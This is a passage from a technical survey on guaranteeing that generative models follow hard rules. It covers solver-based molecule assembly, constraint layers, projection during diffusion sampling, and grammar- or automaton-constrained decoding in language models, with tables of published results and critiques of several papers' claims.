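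Suppose the hospital decides that every transferred patient must have a referral code. A generator trained on the old table has no information about this rule. With a soft constraint, the hospital would have to add a penalty, retrain the generator and possibly search for a new logic weight. With a constraint layer, it would rerun the preparation step on the new formulas, and the guarantee would hold immediately if the layer supports this kind of rule and the rule is compatible with the others. A solver can also take the new formula directly, and researchers have tested such designs on molecules under rules unseen in training. The generator may still need retraining for fidelity, because a network that rarely produces referral codes cannot supply realistic ones.

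### Further training of the model

Further training can weaken rule-following even when every training example is valid. The controls in Zhang and colleagues' sudoku experiments show this. They took a network that had learned from 17-clue puzzles and gave it more supervised training on the same kind of puzzle. They also trained a copy from the same starting point with the reward. The table shows how often each version solved puzzles from other datasets:

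| Test puzzles | Before further training | After more supervised training | After training with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 37 clues | 10.6% | 2.5% | 22.6% |
| 31 to 42 clues | 18.9% | 6.1% | 36.6% |
| Several solutions | 0.7% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training examples. But for networks that started with the other datasets, more supervised training left the transfer results unchanged or slightly better.

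Ordinary fine-tuning can damage consistency that a language model already has. When Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on facts without a logic loss, its negation consistency fell from 0.34 to 0.10, while its implication consistency rose from 0.45 to 0.76. This comparison does not show how long the effect of a logic loss would last, because the original Llama 2 had not learned its consistency from one.

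None of these experiments trains a model with a rule penalty, removes the penalty, and then measures how well the model follows the rule as it learns something else. The claim that tuning must maintain adherence during further training is therefore an inference.

The toy model of the logic weight suggests that the answer depends on the new data. If 5% of the records break a rule, removing a penalty with λ = 9 and continuing to train on the same records would raise the optimal violation rate from 0.5% back to 5%. With new records that all follow the rule, the optimal rate would be zero. The toy model doesn't cover training on an unrelated task. A constraint layer's guarantee doesn't depend on the new data, because its proof holds for any network parameters as long as the layer stays in place.

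A direct experiment would start with two generators trained on the same records, one with a penalty and one without. Researchers would then train copies of both without a penalty, some on clean records, some on records with a known share of violations, and some on an unrelated task. Other copies of the penalty-trained generator would train on the same new data with the penalty still in place. The researchers would measure satisfaction rate and fidelity on a fixed test at regular intervals, and repeat the experiment with several random seeds. If violations rose in the copies that lost the penalty but stayed low in those that kept it, the generator would need the penalty to keep following the rules. If violations stayed low in both, and below the rate of the generator that never had a penalty, the original penalty would have had a lasting effect.

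## Experiments with solvers and projections inside the generator

*Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* presents NSGGM (Neuro-Symbolic Graph Generative Modeling), a molecule generator that accepts new rules without retraining. Its solver never returns a molecule that breaks the encoded rules, but for one rule, more than a third of attempts produced no accepted molecule.

### How NSGGM builds a molecule

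A molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms and whose edges are chemical bonds. Before training, a program cuts each training molecule into fragments, which are single rings or small branched pieces. Each fragment includes a record of the bonds its atoms had to the rest of the molecule. An atom at a cut appears in both neighbouring fragments, so joining two fragments means fusing the two copies into one atom.

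Generation takes four steps:

1. A network turns random numbers into a list of fragments.
2. A second network predicts three things for each fragment: which free bonds it has, which earlier fragment it should attach to, and whether the two should share one atom or a whole bond.
3. A program writes the assembly as a logic problem. Every pair of atoms that could fuse gets a true-or-false variable.
4. Z3, a widely used solver, searches for values that satisfy all the hard rules.

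Some of the hard rules are chemical. Only atoms of the same element can fuse, all the fragments must connect, and no atom can have more bonds than its element allows. Suppose the list contains a pyridine ring and two side groups, each of which attaches to a carbon in the ring. A ring carbon already uses three of its four bonds, so it has room for only one side group, and the solver has to attach the second to a different ring carbon.

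The user's rules are also hard constraints, written as formulas about named chemical groups, such as "quinoline and trifluoromethyl, but no nitro group and no sulfonamide". The network's predictions about attachment enter as soft clauses, which are weighted conditions that the solver may leave unsatisfied. Among the assemblies that meet every hard rule, Z3 looks for the one whose satisfied soft clauses have the highest total weight. The network can therefore influence which valid molecule the solver picks, but it cannot override a rule. Its prediction of free bonds constrains the solver more, because it fixes the version of the fragment that the solver receives, and a poor choice can make the problem unsolvable.

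### A solution, a proof or no verdict

Z3 can find a solution, which directly gives the molecule, or prove that none exists and return a set of conflicting conditions. It can also stop without establishing either, usually because it has run out of time. In the tests with user rules, the limit was 30 seconds per call.

A proof that no solution exists applies only to the list of fragments the solver was given. If the rule requires a phenazine group and the list has none, the solver will correctly report failure, even though suitable molecules exist. The solver may find one if it is given a different list.

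The paper proves that the solver is sound, meaning that every molecule it assembles meets the encoded rules. It also proves that the solver can rebuild any training molecule from its own fragments, provided the vocabulary still contains them. Neither theorem gives the yield, which is how often a new list of fragments leads to a molecule, so it has to be measured.

The guarantee is also weaker than it looks for rules that contain "not". In the encoding, each named group refers to particular fragments on the list. A rule against pyridine prevents those fragments from forming a pyridine group, but it does not exclude a pyridine ring elsewhere in the molecule. For example, a molecule with a quinoline group could satisfy the encoded rule and still contain a pyridine ring, because quinoline is a benzene ring fused to a pyridine ring.

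### Success rates on MolSAT

The same paper introduces MolSAT, a benchmark of 13 rules about 12 chemical groups. One rule requires phenazine, plus benzimidazole or benzothiazole, and forbids trifluoromethyl. Another requires exactly one of pyridine and pyrimidine and exactly one of nitrile and sulfonamide, and allows pyridine and nitrile only together. Nine of the rules have examples in GuacaMol, the molecule dataset used for training, and four have none.

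The table shows the share of NSGGM's attempts that produced a molecule satisfying the rule. A rule is "common" if at least 0.5% of the training molecules satisfy it and "rare" if fewer do.

| Type of rule | Common in training | Rare in training | Absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required groups and forbidden groups | 98.9% | 99.9% | 79.7% |
| A choice between groups | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
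| Mixed conditions | 96.7% | 99.7% and 96.0% | 63.9% |
| Linked either-or choices | 99.6% | 98.9% | 85.6% |

For comparison, the researchers ran two neural generators, MoLeR and GenMol, and filtered their output. Neither produced a suitable molecule for any of the four absent rules in a million attempts per rule. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below three per million. On the common rule with a choice between groups, MoLeR succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and GenMol in 51.0%.

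NSGGM succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on the hardest rule. In the other 36.1%, the solver either proved the list unusable or gave no verdict, rather than returning an invalid molecule. The paper counts these attempts as failures because NSGGM would otherwise be trivially perfect. In a separate run with the same success rate, the 95th percentile of the solver's running time was 27.0 seconds, so fewer than 5% of calls reached the 30-second limit. In most failures, therefore, the solver had probably proved that the list could not work.

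A user who can retry loses little from such failures. At a success rate of 63.9%, a molecule takes 1.6 attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is about 1 in 27,000.

Filtering is a form of rejection sampling, so it is also sound. MoLeR and GenMol with a filter therefore offer the same assurance as NSGGM about their outputs, provided the filter checks the right rule. However, their yield fell short on the absent rules.

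The restriction on "not" may have affected one result. MolSAT defines its rules by searching the whole molecule for each group, which is stricter than the solver's encoding. On one of the rare rules with mixed conditions, the solver found a solution in 100.0% of calls, but only 96.0% of attempts counted as successes. The two figures come from different runs, and the paper does not explain the gap. Such a gap would arise if some molecules satisfied the encoding but failed the search.

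### How the required fragments reach the solver

The solver can only join fragments that are on the list, so the list must include every group the rule requires before the solver starts. In the published procedure, the network generates the list without the rule as input. A program then matches each group named in the rule to positions on the list. The procedure has no step for adding a missing group.

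Some unpublished step probably inserts the required groups, because ordinary sampling cannot easily explain the success rates. Fewer than 1% of the training molecules satisfy the common rule that requires pyridine and nitrile, so a network that imitates the data should seldom list suitable fragments, yet NSGGM succeeded in 98.9% of attempts. For the absent rules, the network would have to produce combinations it never saw in training. The size of the logic problems also fits this explanation, with an average of 626 fusion variables for one absent rule and 96 for molecules without user rules.

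If the program inserts the groups, the comparison with the neural generators is uneven. NSGGM would start each attempt with all the required pieces and only have to connect them. MoLeR and GenMol started from training molecules that already satisfied the rule. For the absent rules, no training molecules did, and the paper does not report what the two generators started from.

GenMol can complete a molecule around given fragments, so a fairer test would give it the same required groups as NSGGM. Another useful control would keep the solver but replace the network with a random choice of the other fragments. The published results show that NSGGM can build molecules under rules without training examples, but not that neural generators would still fail if given the same groups.

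### What the network adds

Without the network's guidance, the solver would still return valid molecules, but they would look less like real ones. The paper measures fidelity with a score based on the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, which compares how a network trained on chemical data responds to generated and real molecules. A score of 100 is a perfect match. The researchers removed the network's predictions one at a time and generated 10,000 molecules with each version:

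| Version | Distribution score | Molecules in disconnected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 86.1 | 0.0% |
| No prediction of which fragment to attach to | 49.2 | 62.5% |
| No prediction of atom or bond sharing | 63.0 | 22.8% |
| Most frequent version of each fragment | 62.4 | 0.0% |

For this test, the researchers switched off the rule that all fragments must connect. Some of the fall from 86.1 to 49.2 may therefore come from molecules that had broken into pieces, which the full system would not return. The last row is easier to interpret because its molecules stayed connected. Their score still fell by 23.7 points because the fragments had less suitable free bonds.

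Despite its enforcement, NSGGM had lower fidelity than an older text-based network on the same collection. The older network scored 91.3, although only 95.9% of its molecules were chemically valid. These scores come from generation without user rules, and the paper gives no distribution score for the molecules built under the MolSAT rules.

### Valid answers that are still wrong

*Casper* applies hard rules to prediction tasks, where the output is a set of categories, such as the digit in each cell of a puzzle. Its results therefore don't measure the variety of generated data.

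Like the constraint layer for tables, Casper has a preparation step that checks for conflicts between rules. Casper then assigns a value to each category in a fixed order. If the network's most probable value is still permitted, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, the layer selects the most probable permitted value and changes the probabilities so that this value has the highest one.

Suppose a network assigns these probabilities to a patient's arrival type: 0.5 for emergency, 0.3 for appointment and 0.2 for transfer. If an earlier value rules out emergency, the layer chooses appointment. With a margin of 0.01, it lowers emergency to 0.395, raises appointment to 0.405 and leaves transfer at 0.2. The proof requires only that some combination of values satisfies all the rules. The result may not be the most probable valid combination, because an early choice can force poor choices later.

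The main test asked for the cheapest route across maps from Warcraft II. "Valid" routes connect the two corners, and "cheapest" routes are also the best possible:

| Version | 12×12, valid | 12×12, cheapest | 30×30, valid | 30×30, cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Layer added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the layer, then removed | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
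| Trained and used with the layer | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the large maps, Casper's routes were always valid, but only 12.1% had the minimum cost, and 40.5% were within 10% of it. The other exact methods timed out, and the approximate methods that finished gave valid routes at most 6.1% of the time. The encoded rule allows a route to visit a square twice, so the researchers removed any loops before scoring each method.

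The comparison leaves out systems in which a network estimates how hard each square is to cross and a standard shortest-path program then finds the route. Such a program always returns a valid route, but the researchers excluded these systems because they wanted the network to predict the route directly. A user who only needs good routes might prefer such a system.

The third row of the table helps show whether a network learns the rules while a layer enforces them. Trained with the layer and then run without it, the network produced valid routes on small maps 60.5% of the time, slightly less often than the plain network, and on large maps 9.4% of the time, slightly more often. Nearly all of the rule-following came from the layer, so a designer who removes it after training should expect the violations to return.

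In an arithmetic test, a network with the layer read 256 handwritten digits and predicted their total. The rule required the predicted digits to add up to the predicted total, and they always did. But the total was correct only 10.3% of the time, because one misread digit can make it wrong. Without the layer, the total was correct 0.8% of the time.

The Sudoku results are harder to interpret. One network read the handwritten clues, then another filled in the board. With Casper, 66.0% of the boards were correct, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch, the best approximate method. If each puzzle has only one solution, every wrong board must change a clue or repeat a digit in a row, column or box.

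The setup allows both errors. Casper applied the rule against repeats separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Every cell belongs to three of these groups, so removing a repeat from a row can create one in a column. The theorem covers rules that the layer compiles together, so it does not guarantee that the whole board follows the rules when the groups are corrected separately. The system recovered from 94.2% of misread clues, so they probably explain few of the errors.

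The researchers may have treated the groups separately to limit computing time. The bound on Casper's preparation time grows exponentially with the number of earlier cells that affect a later one. In sudoku, the last cell in any order shares a group with 20 earlier cells. With nine possible digits, the bound therefore contains a factor of at least 9²¹, or about 10²⁰.

The 66.0% also excludes the pipeline's final steps, in which another network blanked out doubtful cells and an exact solver written in Prolog, a logic programming language, completed the board again. These steps raised accuracy to 84.7% with Casper and 81.0% with CTSketch. The exact solver removed most of the difference between the two methods.

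### Correcting a sample at every step

GenCO, which Aaron Ferber and colleagues published in 2024, passed a generator's raw output through an optimisation solver during training, so the training loss scored only designs that met the solver's rules, such as valid game levels. Training could then focus on matching the data, but it needed repeated solver calls, and designs were guaranteed to follow the rules only when the solver returned a valid solution.

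In *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025) instead placed the optimisation inside a diffusion model's sampling process. After each denoising step, their method, Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion, moves the partly finished sample to the nearest point that satisfies the rules, an operation called projection.

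Suppose the sample has a haemoglobin minimum of 13.0 and a maximum of 11.5. Projecting it to the nearest valid point changes both values to 12.25. The next step can then adjust the corrected record to look more like the data. Projecting only at the end would also make the record valid, but the model could not then repair any damage to realism.

For many rules, the program finds the projection by trial and improvement. It minimises

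distance moved + a × violation + (b/2) × violation²,

where it raises the weights a and b until the violation is small enough. This resembles a soft penalty in training, except that the program changes one sample and leaves the network alone. It stops when the violation falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

Christopher and colleagues guarantee feasibility for convex rule sets, in which the point halfway between any two valid points is also valid. The guarantee also requires at least one point that satisfies the rules with room to spare. They promise "certifiably consistent" samples in the abstract without stating these conditions. Even for convex rules, the proof covers the point to which the calculation converges, and a program may stop before reaching it. With a tolerance of 0.01, it could stop at a minimum of 12.254 and a maximum of 12.246, which breaks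 the ordering rule.

Some rules allow an exact projection without this search. In one experiment, the model generated images of a material in which a chosen number of pixels had to be below zero, representing damage. The program can select that many pixels and change their values directly. Solving this problem exactly guarantees that the images follow the rule. Christopher and colleagues attribute the guarantee to convexity, but the rule is not convex. With two pixels and exactly one below zero, the images (−1, 1) and (1, −1) are both valid, but their midpoint (0, 0) is not.

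Avoiding collisions is also a non-convex problem, because a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but the path halfway between may go through it. The projection can therefore settle on a path that still collides, or fail to coordinate several robots. On maps with practical layouts, the method found a feasible plan in 100% of cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. A competing method that combined diffusion with search succeeded in 45% of cases with nine robots. These measured success rates are good for a hard problem, but they don't guarantee safety.

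For molecules, the program used a chemical filter to find five kinds of unwanted substructure and then rewrote them. For example, it might replace a triple bond with a double or single one. None of the final molecules contained any of the five, while each appeared in 8.0% to 16.9% of the plain diffusion model's output. A second rule required molecules to be new, and violations of it fell from 70.8% to 1.4%. Christopher and colleagues describe molecules that pass the chemical filter as "non-toxic", but the experiment did not measure toxicity.

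Stricter rules also reduced the number of useful results. One experiment limited a score for how difficult a molecule is to make. Moving from the loosest limit to the strictest reduced the number of valid molecules from 938 to 353, and the number of new ones among them from 121 to 36. No molecule exceeded the limit in either case.

In a test on text, a separate classifier network scored each passage for toxicity, and the rule required the score to stay below a threshold. The reported violation rate was zero at all three thresholds, but the classifier can misjudge harmful text. Perplexity rose from 46.7 without the correction to between 54.9 and 61.6 with it, so the text became less fluent.

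NSGGM and Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion also differ in what they return when they reach their time or iteration limit. NSGGM returns nothing if Z3 gives no verdict, which lowers its yield but keeps its guarantee. Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion's projection procedure returns its latest sample after the last iteration, even if that sample still violates a constraint. A designer can add an exact check and discard the samples that fail it, which restores soundness for the returned samples but lowers the yield.

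### Running costs

For rules with training examples, NSGGM was usually slower than sampling and filtering. The table gives the time per valid molecule for four of the MolSAT rules, in seconds:

| Rule | Training molecules that satisfy it | NSGGM | MoLeR | GenMol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required and forbidden groups | 12,370 | 0.769 | 0.895 | 0.039 |
| Mixed conditions, common | 26,704 | 4.898 | 0.890 | 0.039 |
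| Mixed conditions, rare | 387 | 0.969 | 2.259 | 0.090 |
| Linked choices, absent | 0 | 8.933 | None found | None found |

GenMol was between 7 and 126 times as fast as NSGGM on the nine rules with training examples, partly because it generated many molecules at once on a graphics processor while NSGGM worked on one at a time. Still, a chemist who needs molecules that follow a common rule could save time by generating many candidates and checking them. The solver is most useful when valid candidates are too rare to find this way.

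User rules made the solver much slower. Without them, problems with an average of 151 fusion variables took a median of 41 milliseconds. With one of the common MolSAT rules, problems with 138 variables took 532 milliseconds, about 13 times as long, though the two tests may have used different machines. The median rose to 5.1 seconds for the absent rule with 626 variables. Across the MolSAT rules, time grew roughly with the number of variables to the power of 1.45. This is well below the exponential growth possible in the worst case, but it was measured only on the problems in the benchmark.

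Casper avoids a general search when it produces an answer, which keeps its running time low once the preparation is complete. In the arithmetic test with 256 digits, one pass through the training data took 62 seconds, while a version that solved each projection with a standard optimisation package took 815. The exact methods in the comparison timed out with only 16 digits. On the large Warcraft maps, CTSketch was faster than Casper, taking 18 seconds per pass instead of 81, but its routes were rarely valid.

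Christopher and colleagues report no running times. Their method repeats the projection throughout sampling, so the amount of computation depends on the number of denoising steps and the work in each projection. With 1,000 denoising steps and 50 updates per projection, for example, one sample would need 50,000 updates in addition to the network's calculations. The program can start each projection from the previous result, which should reduce the number of updates when the sample changes little between steps.

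## Measurements of rule-bound decoding in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so token masking can enforce a rule before each token instead of correcting the finished output. Masking guarantees that completed outputs obey the encoded rule, but it also changes how often the model produces each valid output. Much recent research on masking tries to correct this side effect.

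### Tracking a partial text

Many rules can be expressed as a finite automaton, a set of states in which each new word determines the next state. Collura and colleagues, who developed the TRIDENT search, give the example of a text that must contain the words "cat" and "politician". The automaton only has to track which of the two words have appeared so far. If the text ends with either word missing, the automaton enters a dead state, from which no continuation can satisfy the rule.

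Before each token, the program takes three steps:

1. It finds the automaton's state for the text so far.
2. It checks, for every token in the vocabulary, whether the text plus that token could still grow into a valid output. If not, it sets the token's probability to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and samples from them.

Suppose the text contains "cat" but not "politician", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to ending the text, 0.3 to "and" and 0.2 to "the". Ending now would break the rule, so the program sets that probability to 0. It then rescales the other two, to 0.6 for "and" and 0.4 for "the".

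Program code can nest brackets to any depth, and a finite automaton cannot check that they all match. The designer instead writes a context-free grammar for such rules, and a parser keeps a stack of the open brackets. The parser reads units such as names, numbers and operators, which often don't line up with a language model's tokens. A token may hold half a keyword, or the end of a name and the bracket after it.

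In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) handle this with a table computed in advance. For each position inside a half-finished unit, the table lists the sequences of units that each token could produce. The parser then only checks which sequences the grammar permits. Their tool, GreatGramma, computes the mask in 5 to 32 milliseconds per token and prepares a new grammar about 18 times as fast as earlier tools.

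### Why every completed output is valid

The proof is by induction on the length of the text. The empty text can be extended to a valid output, provided the rule allows at least one. Masking permits only tokens that keep a valid output possible, so the text can still be extended to one after every step. The program permits the end marker only when the text already satisfies the rule, so any text that finishes with that marker is valid, whatever probabilities the model assigned.

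As with the constraint layer for tables, the guarantee covers only the encoded rule, here a grammar that may not match the programs its author meant to allow. The guarantee also depends on a correct check. Park and colleagues found errors in existing tools, some of which masked tokens that the grammar permits. With such an error, completed outputs are still valid, but the model cannot produce some valid outputs. A check that permits tokens the grammar forbids would break the guarantee.

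The proof does not cover text that the program cuts off at a length limit. If the hospital's model has a limit of 200 tokens per patient record, it may reach that limit in the middle of a long comment. The record then lacks its closing bracket, even though the rules allowed every token in it.

TRIDENT avoids this by computing the minimum number of tokens each state needs to reach a valid ending. In the example, "cat" and the end marker take one token each and "politician" takes three. An empty text therefore needs at least five tokens, and a text with only "cat" needs at least four. The program masks any token that would leave fewer remaining tokens than the new state needs.

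This count has to include the pieces of an unfinished word. TRIDENT's pseudocode, as printed, changes state only when a word is complete, so near the limit it can mask the remaining pieces of a word that would have fit.

### How masking changes the choice of output

Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of its continuations after B are.

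| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Valid outputs as a share of all outputs | Share of valid outputs | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 100% | 10% | 91.7% | 10% |

Among the model's own valid outputs, about 8% start with A. With masking, 90% of outputs still start with A, because the program permits A whenever it can lead to a valid output. The program then forces the text into one of the rare valid continuations. Rejection sampling would give the correct 8% but would need about nine attempts per output.

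Rescaling causes the distortion. If the invalid continuations after A all begin with a forbidden second token, the program divides the remaining probabilities by 0.01, which makes every valid output that starts with A 100 times as likely. It removes nothing after B, so outputs that start with B keep their original probabilities. To preserve the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, the program would have to multiply them all by the same number, here 1/0.109, or about 9.2.

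In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of the PyTorch library. The model gave a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, a function that this version no longer has, and 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gave only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

With masking, the most likely answer became `matrix_power`, at 57.70%, a function that exists but gives the wrong answer. The program had to permit the token "matrix" because several existing functions start with it. After "matrix_", the model gave "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask removed it and "power" took its place.

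In rule-bound decoding, fidelity means how closely the outputs follow the model's own distribution over valid outputs. Perfect fidelity requires multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model would then produce a valid ending. In the example, A would get 0.9 × 0.01 and B would get 0.1 × 1, which restores the shares of 8.3% and 91.7%. Calculating that chance exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, so every practical method approximates it.

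### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

For this calculation, Ctrl-G, which Honghua Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model (HMM), a simpler model that moves between a fixed number of hidden states and produces one token at each step. The HMM is trained on text sampled from the language model, so that it roughly imitates how that model continues a text.

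In an HMM, the chance of a valid ending depends only on the automaton's state q, the hidden state b and the number of tokens left, k. A program can therefore fill in a table backwards from the end of the text. With no tokens left, the chance W is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For longer endings,

W(q, b, k) = Σ P(b′ | b) × P(token | b′) × W(q′, b′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over every next hidden state b′ and every token, and q′ is the automaton's state after that token. When the language model writes the text, the program multiplies each token's probability by the matching chance from the table.

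The calculation is exact for the HMM if each text leads to a single automaton state, but such automata can be huge. For example, if the 20th token from the end must be a keyword, the state has to record which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, because the text could end at any point. This takes about a million states. A nondeterministic automaton, in which one text can follow several paths at once, needs only about 20 states.

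With several paths, however, the sum can count the same ending more than once, and an exact count is intractable in general. Sun and Meel (2026) therefore estimate the count in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*. Their system, NFA-LM, randomly samples valid endings, working backwards from the last token, and assigns each ending to only one path. It estimates the total from the number of samples.

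The validity of the output does not depend on the estimate's accuracy. Sun and Meel show, in the proof of a lemma, that the estimate is zero whenever the HMM gives a valid ending no chance. For the last token, the program checks the automaton directly instead of estimating. If the program estimated A's chance of a valid ending at 2% instead of 1%, A would start about 15% of the outputs instead of 8%, but all the completed outputs would still be valid. A poor estimate can reduce yield, though, because the program has no token to choose if it wrongly estimates zero for all of them.

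How closely the output distribution matches that of exact HMM-guided decoding depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Sun and Meel prove that, with high probability, the total variation distance between the two is at most nε, where n is the number of tokens in the text and ε is the permitted relative error. In their experiments, ε was 0.1 and texts had up to 64 tokens, so the bound was as high as 6.4. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the bound guaranteed nothing for texts of 10 tokens or more.

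The measured errors were much smaller. In the 232 tests where the researchers could calculate exact values, the largest relative error was about 0.3%. If every estimate were that accurate, the same argument would limit the total difference to about 0.2 for 64 tokens. The theorem doesn't cover the gap between the HMM and the language model, which Sun and Meel acknowledge as a limitation.

The tests covered 500 rules about keywords, such as one requiring a keyword on both sides of the word "and". The table shows the results for the language model Gemma-4-E2B. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded the valid texts on a scale from 1 to 4.

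| Method | Valid text returned | Average time | Quality of valid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Token masking (XGrammar) | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G's failures were timeouts and memory errors, not broken rules, so its 43.4% reflects how often it produced an output. These failures occurred mostly on the larger rules, so its quality score comes from an easier set of tests. Sun and Meel attribute its higher score to its exact calculation, but an error of 0.3% seems too small to explain the difference.

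Masking alone was about eleven times as fast as NFA-LM but produced worse text. In one case, "uses" had to appear on both sides of "and". With masking, the model wrote a normal sentence without the second "uses", then repeated "end" dozens of times and added "and uses" near the length limit. The grader scored this text 1.5 and NFA-LM's version 3.0.

### Going back to an earlier token

AdapTrack needs no second model. It initially estimates that every continuation is valid and lowers those estimates when it encounters forbidden tokens. It then keeps each earlier token with a probability equal to the token's new probability divided by its old one.

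In the example with A and B, the program starts with A 90% of the time. When it does, it finds that 99% of the next tokens are forbidden and lowers A's probability from 90% to 8.3%. It then keeps A with probability 8.3/90, or about 9.2%, and otherwise switches to B. It therefore ends up with A in 90% × 9.2% = 8.3% of cases, which is the correct share.

Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack returns only valid outputs and that the outputs it has explored keep their relative probabilities. The distribution as a whole may still be inexact, because AdapTrack treats a branch it has not visited as fully valid, even if most of that branch's continuations would break the rule.

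To measure task accuracy, they used functions that TensorFlow, another programming library, had moved to longer names. The model had to call the right function, and the program permitted only names that exist in the newer version. A second test used code from GitHub that calls the same functions. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems, for which the rule required type-correct TypeScript code. The table shows how often the first answer of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B was correct:

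| Test | No enforcement | Token masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed TensorFlow functions | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The paper's headline improvement of 360.87% comes from the first test, where the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek Coder, rose from 11.0% to 50.6%. With AdapTrack, almost half of its answers were still wrong, even though the mask excluded names that do not exist.

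On general programming problems, the gains were smaller, and enforcement sometimes made results worse. StarCoder2 solved 56.7% of the MBPP problems without enforcement, 52.1% with masking and 54.4% with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the type checker. A correct program should pass the check, so enforcement should not have changed answers that were already right. The checker probably rejected some valid code or took too long, since the program restarted whenever a check exceeded 60 seconds.

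A separate test measured fidelity on problems in four small formal languages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. AdapTrack averaged 9.97 and masking averaged 11.46. Both figures include the same unknown constant, so only the difference of about 1.5 is meaningful. As for speed, AdapTrack ran the language model about 20% more often than masking when the old function names were valid and about 60% more often when they were not.

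### Learning the correction in advance

Someone who uses the same grammar many times can learn the correction once. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model called SHIM to do this. They generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record whether each one satisfies the grammar. SHIM then learns to predict that result from the parser's state, the progress within the current unit and the next token. During decoding, the program multiplies the probability of each permitted token by SHIM's prediction.

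The guarantee still holds because a masked token's probability is zero and stays zero after the multiplication. An inaccurate SHIM can therefore affect only which valid output the model produces.

The main test used 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The comparison included ASAp, an older method that remembers dead ends from earlier samples and avoids them in later ones. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each grammar:

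| Method | KL divergence | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 0.165 | 2.97 s |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 s |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 s |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 s |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 s |

The logistic regression, a simple statistical model, brought the outputs more than four times as close to the target as masking did. It was also slightly faster, probably because it avoided choices that force long endings. ASAp improves with use, but the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar because it was slow, so it might have done better with more time.

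The logistic regression correction improved fidelity on three of four database queries but worsened it on the fourth, where the divergence rose from 0.251 to 0.375. That query combined two tables, which the parser's states may not describe well enough.

Özgü and colleagues measured divergence only on valid outputs that appeared among 1,000 unmasked samples. This excludes valid outputs that the model almost never produces without masking, even if masking makes them common. The study reports no task accuracy, so it is unknown whether the formulas and queries solved more problems.

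### Searching for a probable valid text

The methods described so far are designed to sample valid outputs in the right proportions. TRIDENT instead searches for a single valid output with a high probability. It uses beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps those with the highest scores.

Masking keeps these texts away from dead states, but the model might put off a required word until the limit forces it in. TRIDENT therefore raises the scores of tokens that lead towards a valid ending. The strength of this push, between 0 and 1, is

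α = α_min + (1 − α_min) × min(1, (d/r)^γ),

where d is the number of tokens still needed, r is the number left, and the designer chooses α_min and γ.

With α_min = 0.5 and γ = 1, a text that needs four more tokens and has 16 left gets a push of 0.625. With only four left, the push is 1. The program closes that fraction of the gap between a useful token's log probability and that of the most probable token. If the two log probabilities are −4.5 and −0.5, a push of 0.625 raises the useful token's to about −2, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 1.1% to 13.5%.

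Collura and colleagues report that their method's outputs always satisfied the rules in two tasks, labelling sequences of images and writing sentences that contain given words. They also report higher accuracy on the images, text quality that matches or exceeds that of competing methods, and shorter running times for the same number of partial texts. The method does not aim for fidelity, since the push deliberately changes the model's probabilities and the search returns a probable text instead of a random sample. However, the program ranks the finished texts by the model's original probabilities.

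### Tuning the choice among valid outputs

A designer can also train the language model to make better choices under the mask. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, without needing correct answers. For each input, the model samples three outputs at random and finds a fourth by beam search, all with masking. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each output two scores, one for how probable the output is given the input and one for how well the copy could reconstruct the input from the output.

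As with DDReasoner's puzzle solutions, training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group and lowers the probability of those that score worse.

All the outputs in the comparison below used masking, so the grammar was the same before and after training. The tasks were translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language, sorting research abstracts into fields, and finding names in text. The accuracy scores run from 0 to 1:

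| Task and model size | Most probable token at each step | Beam search | Most probable token, after GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1 billion parameters | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Glosses, 8 billion | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
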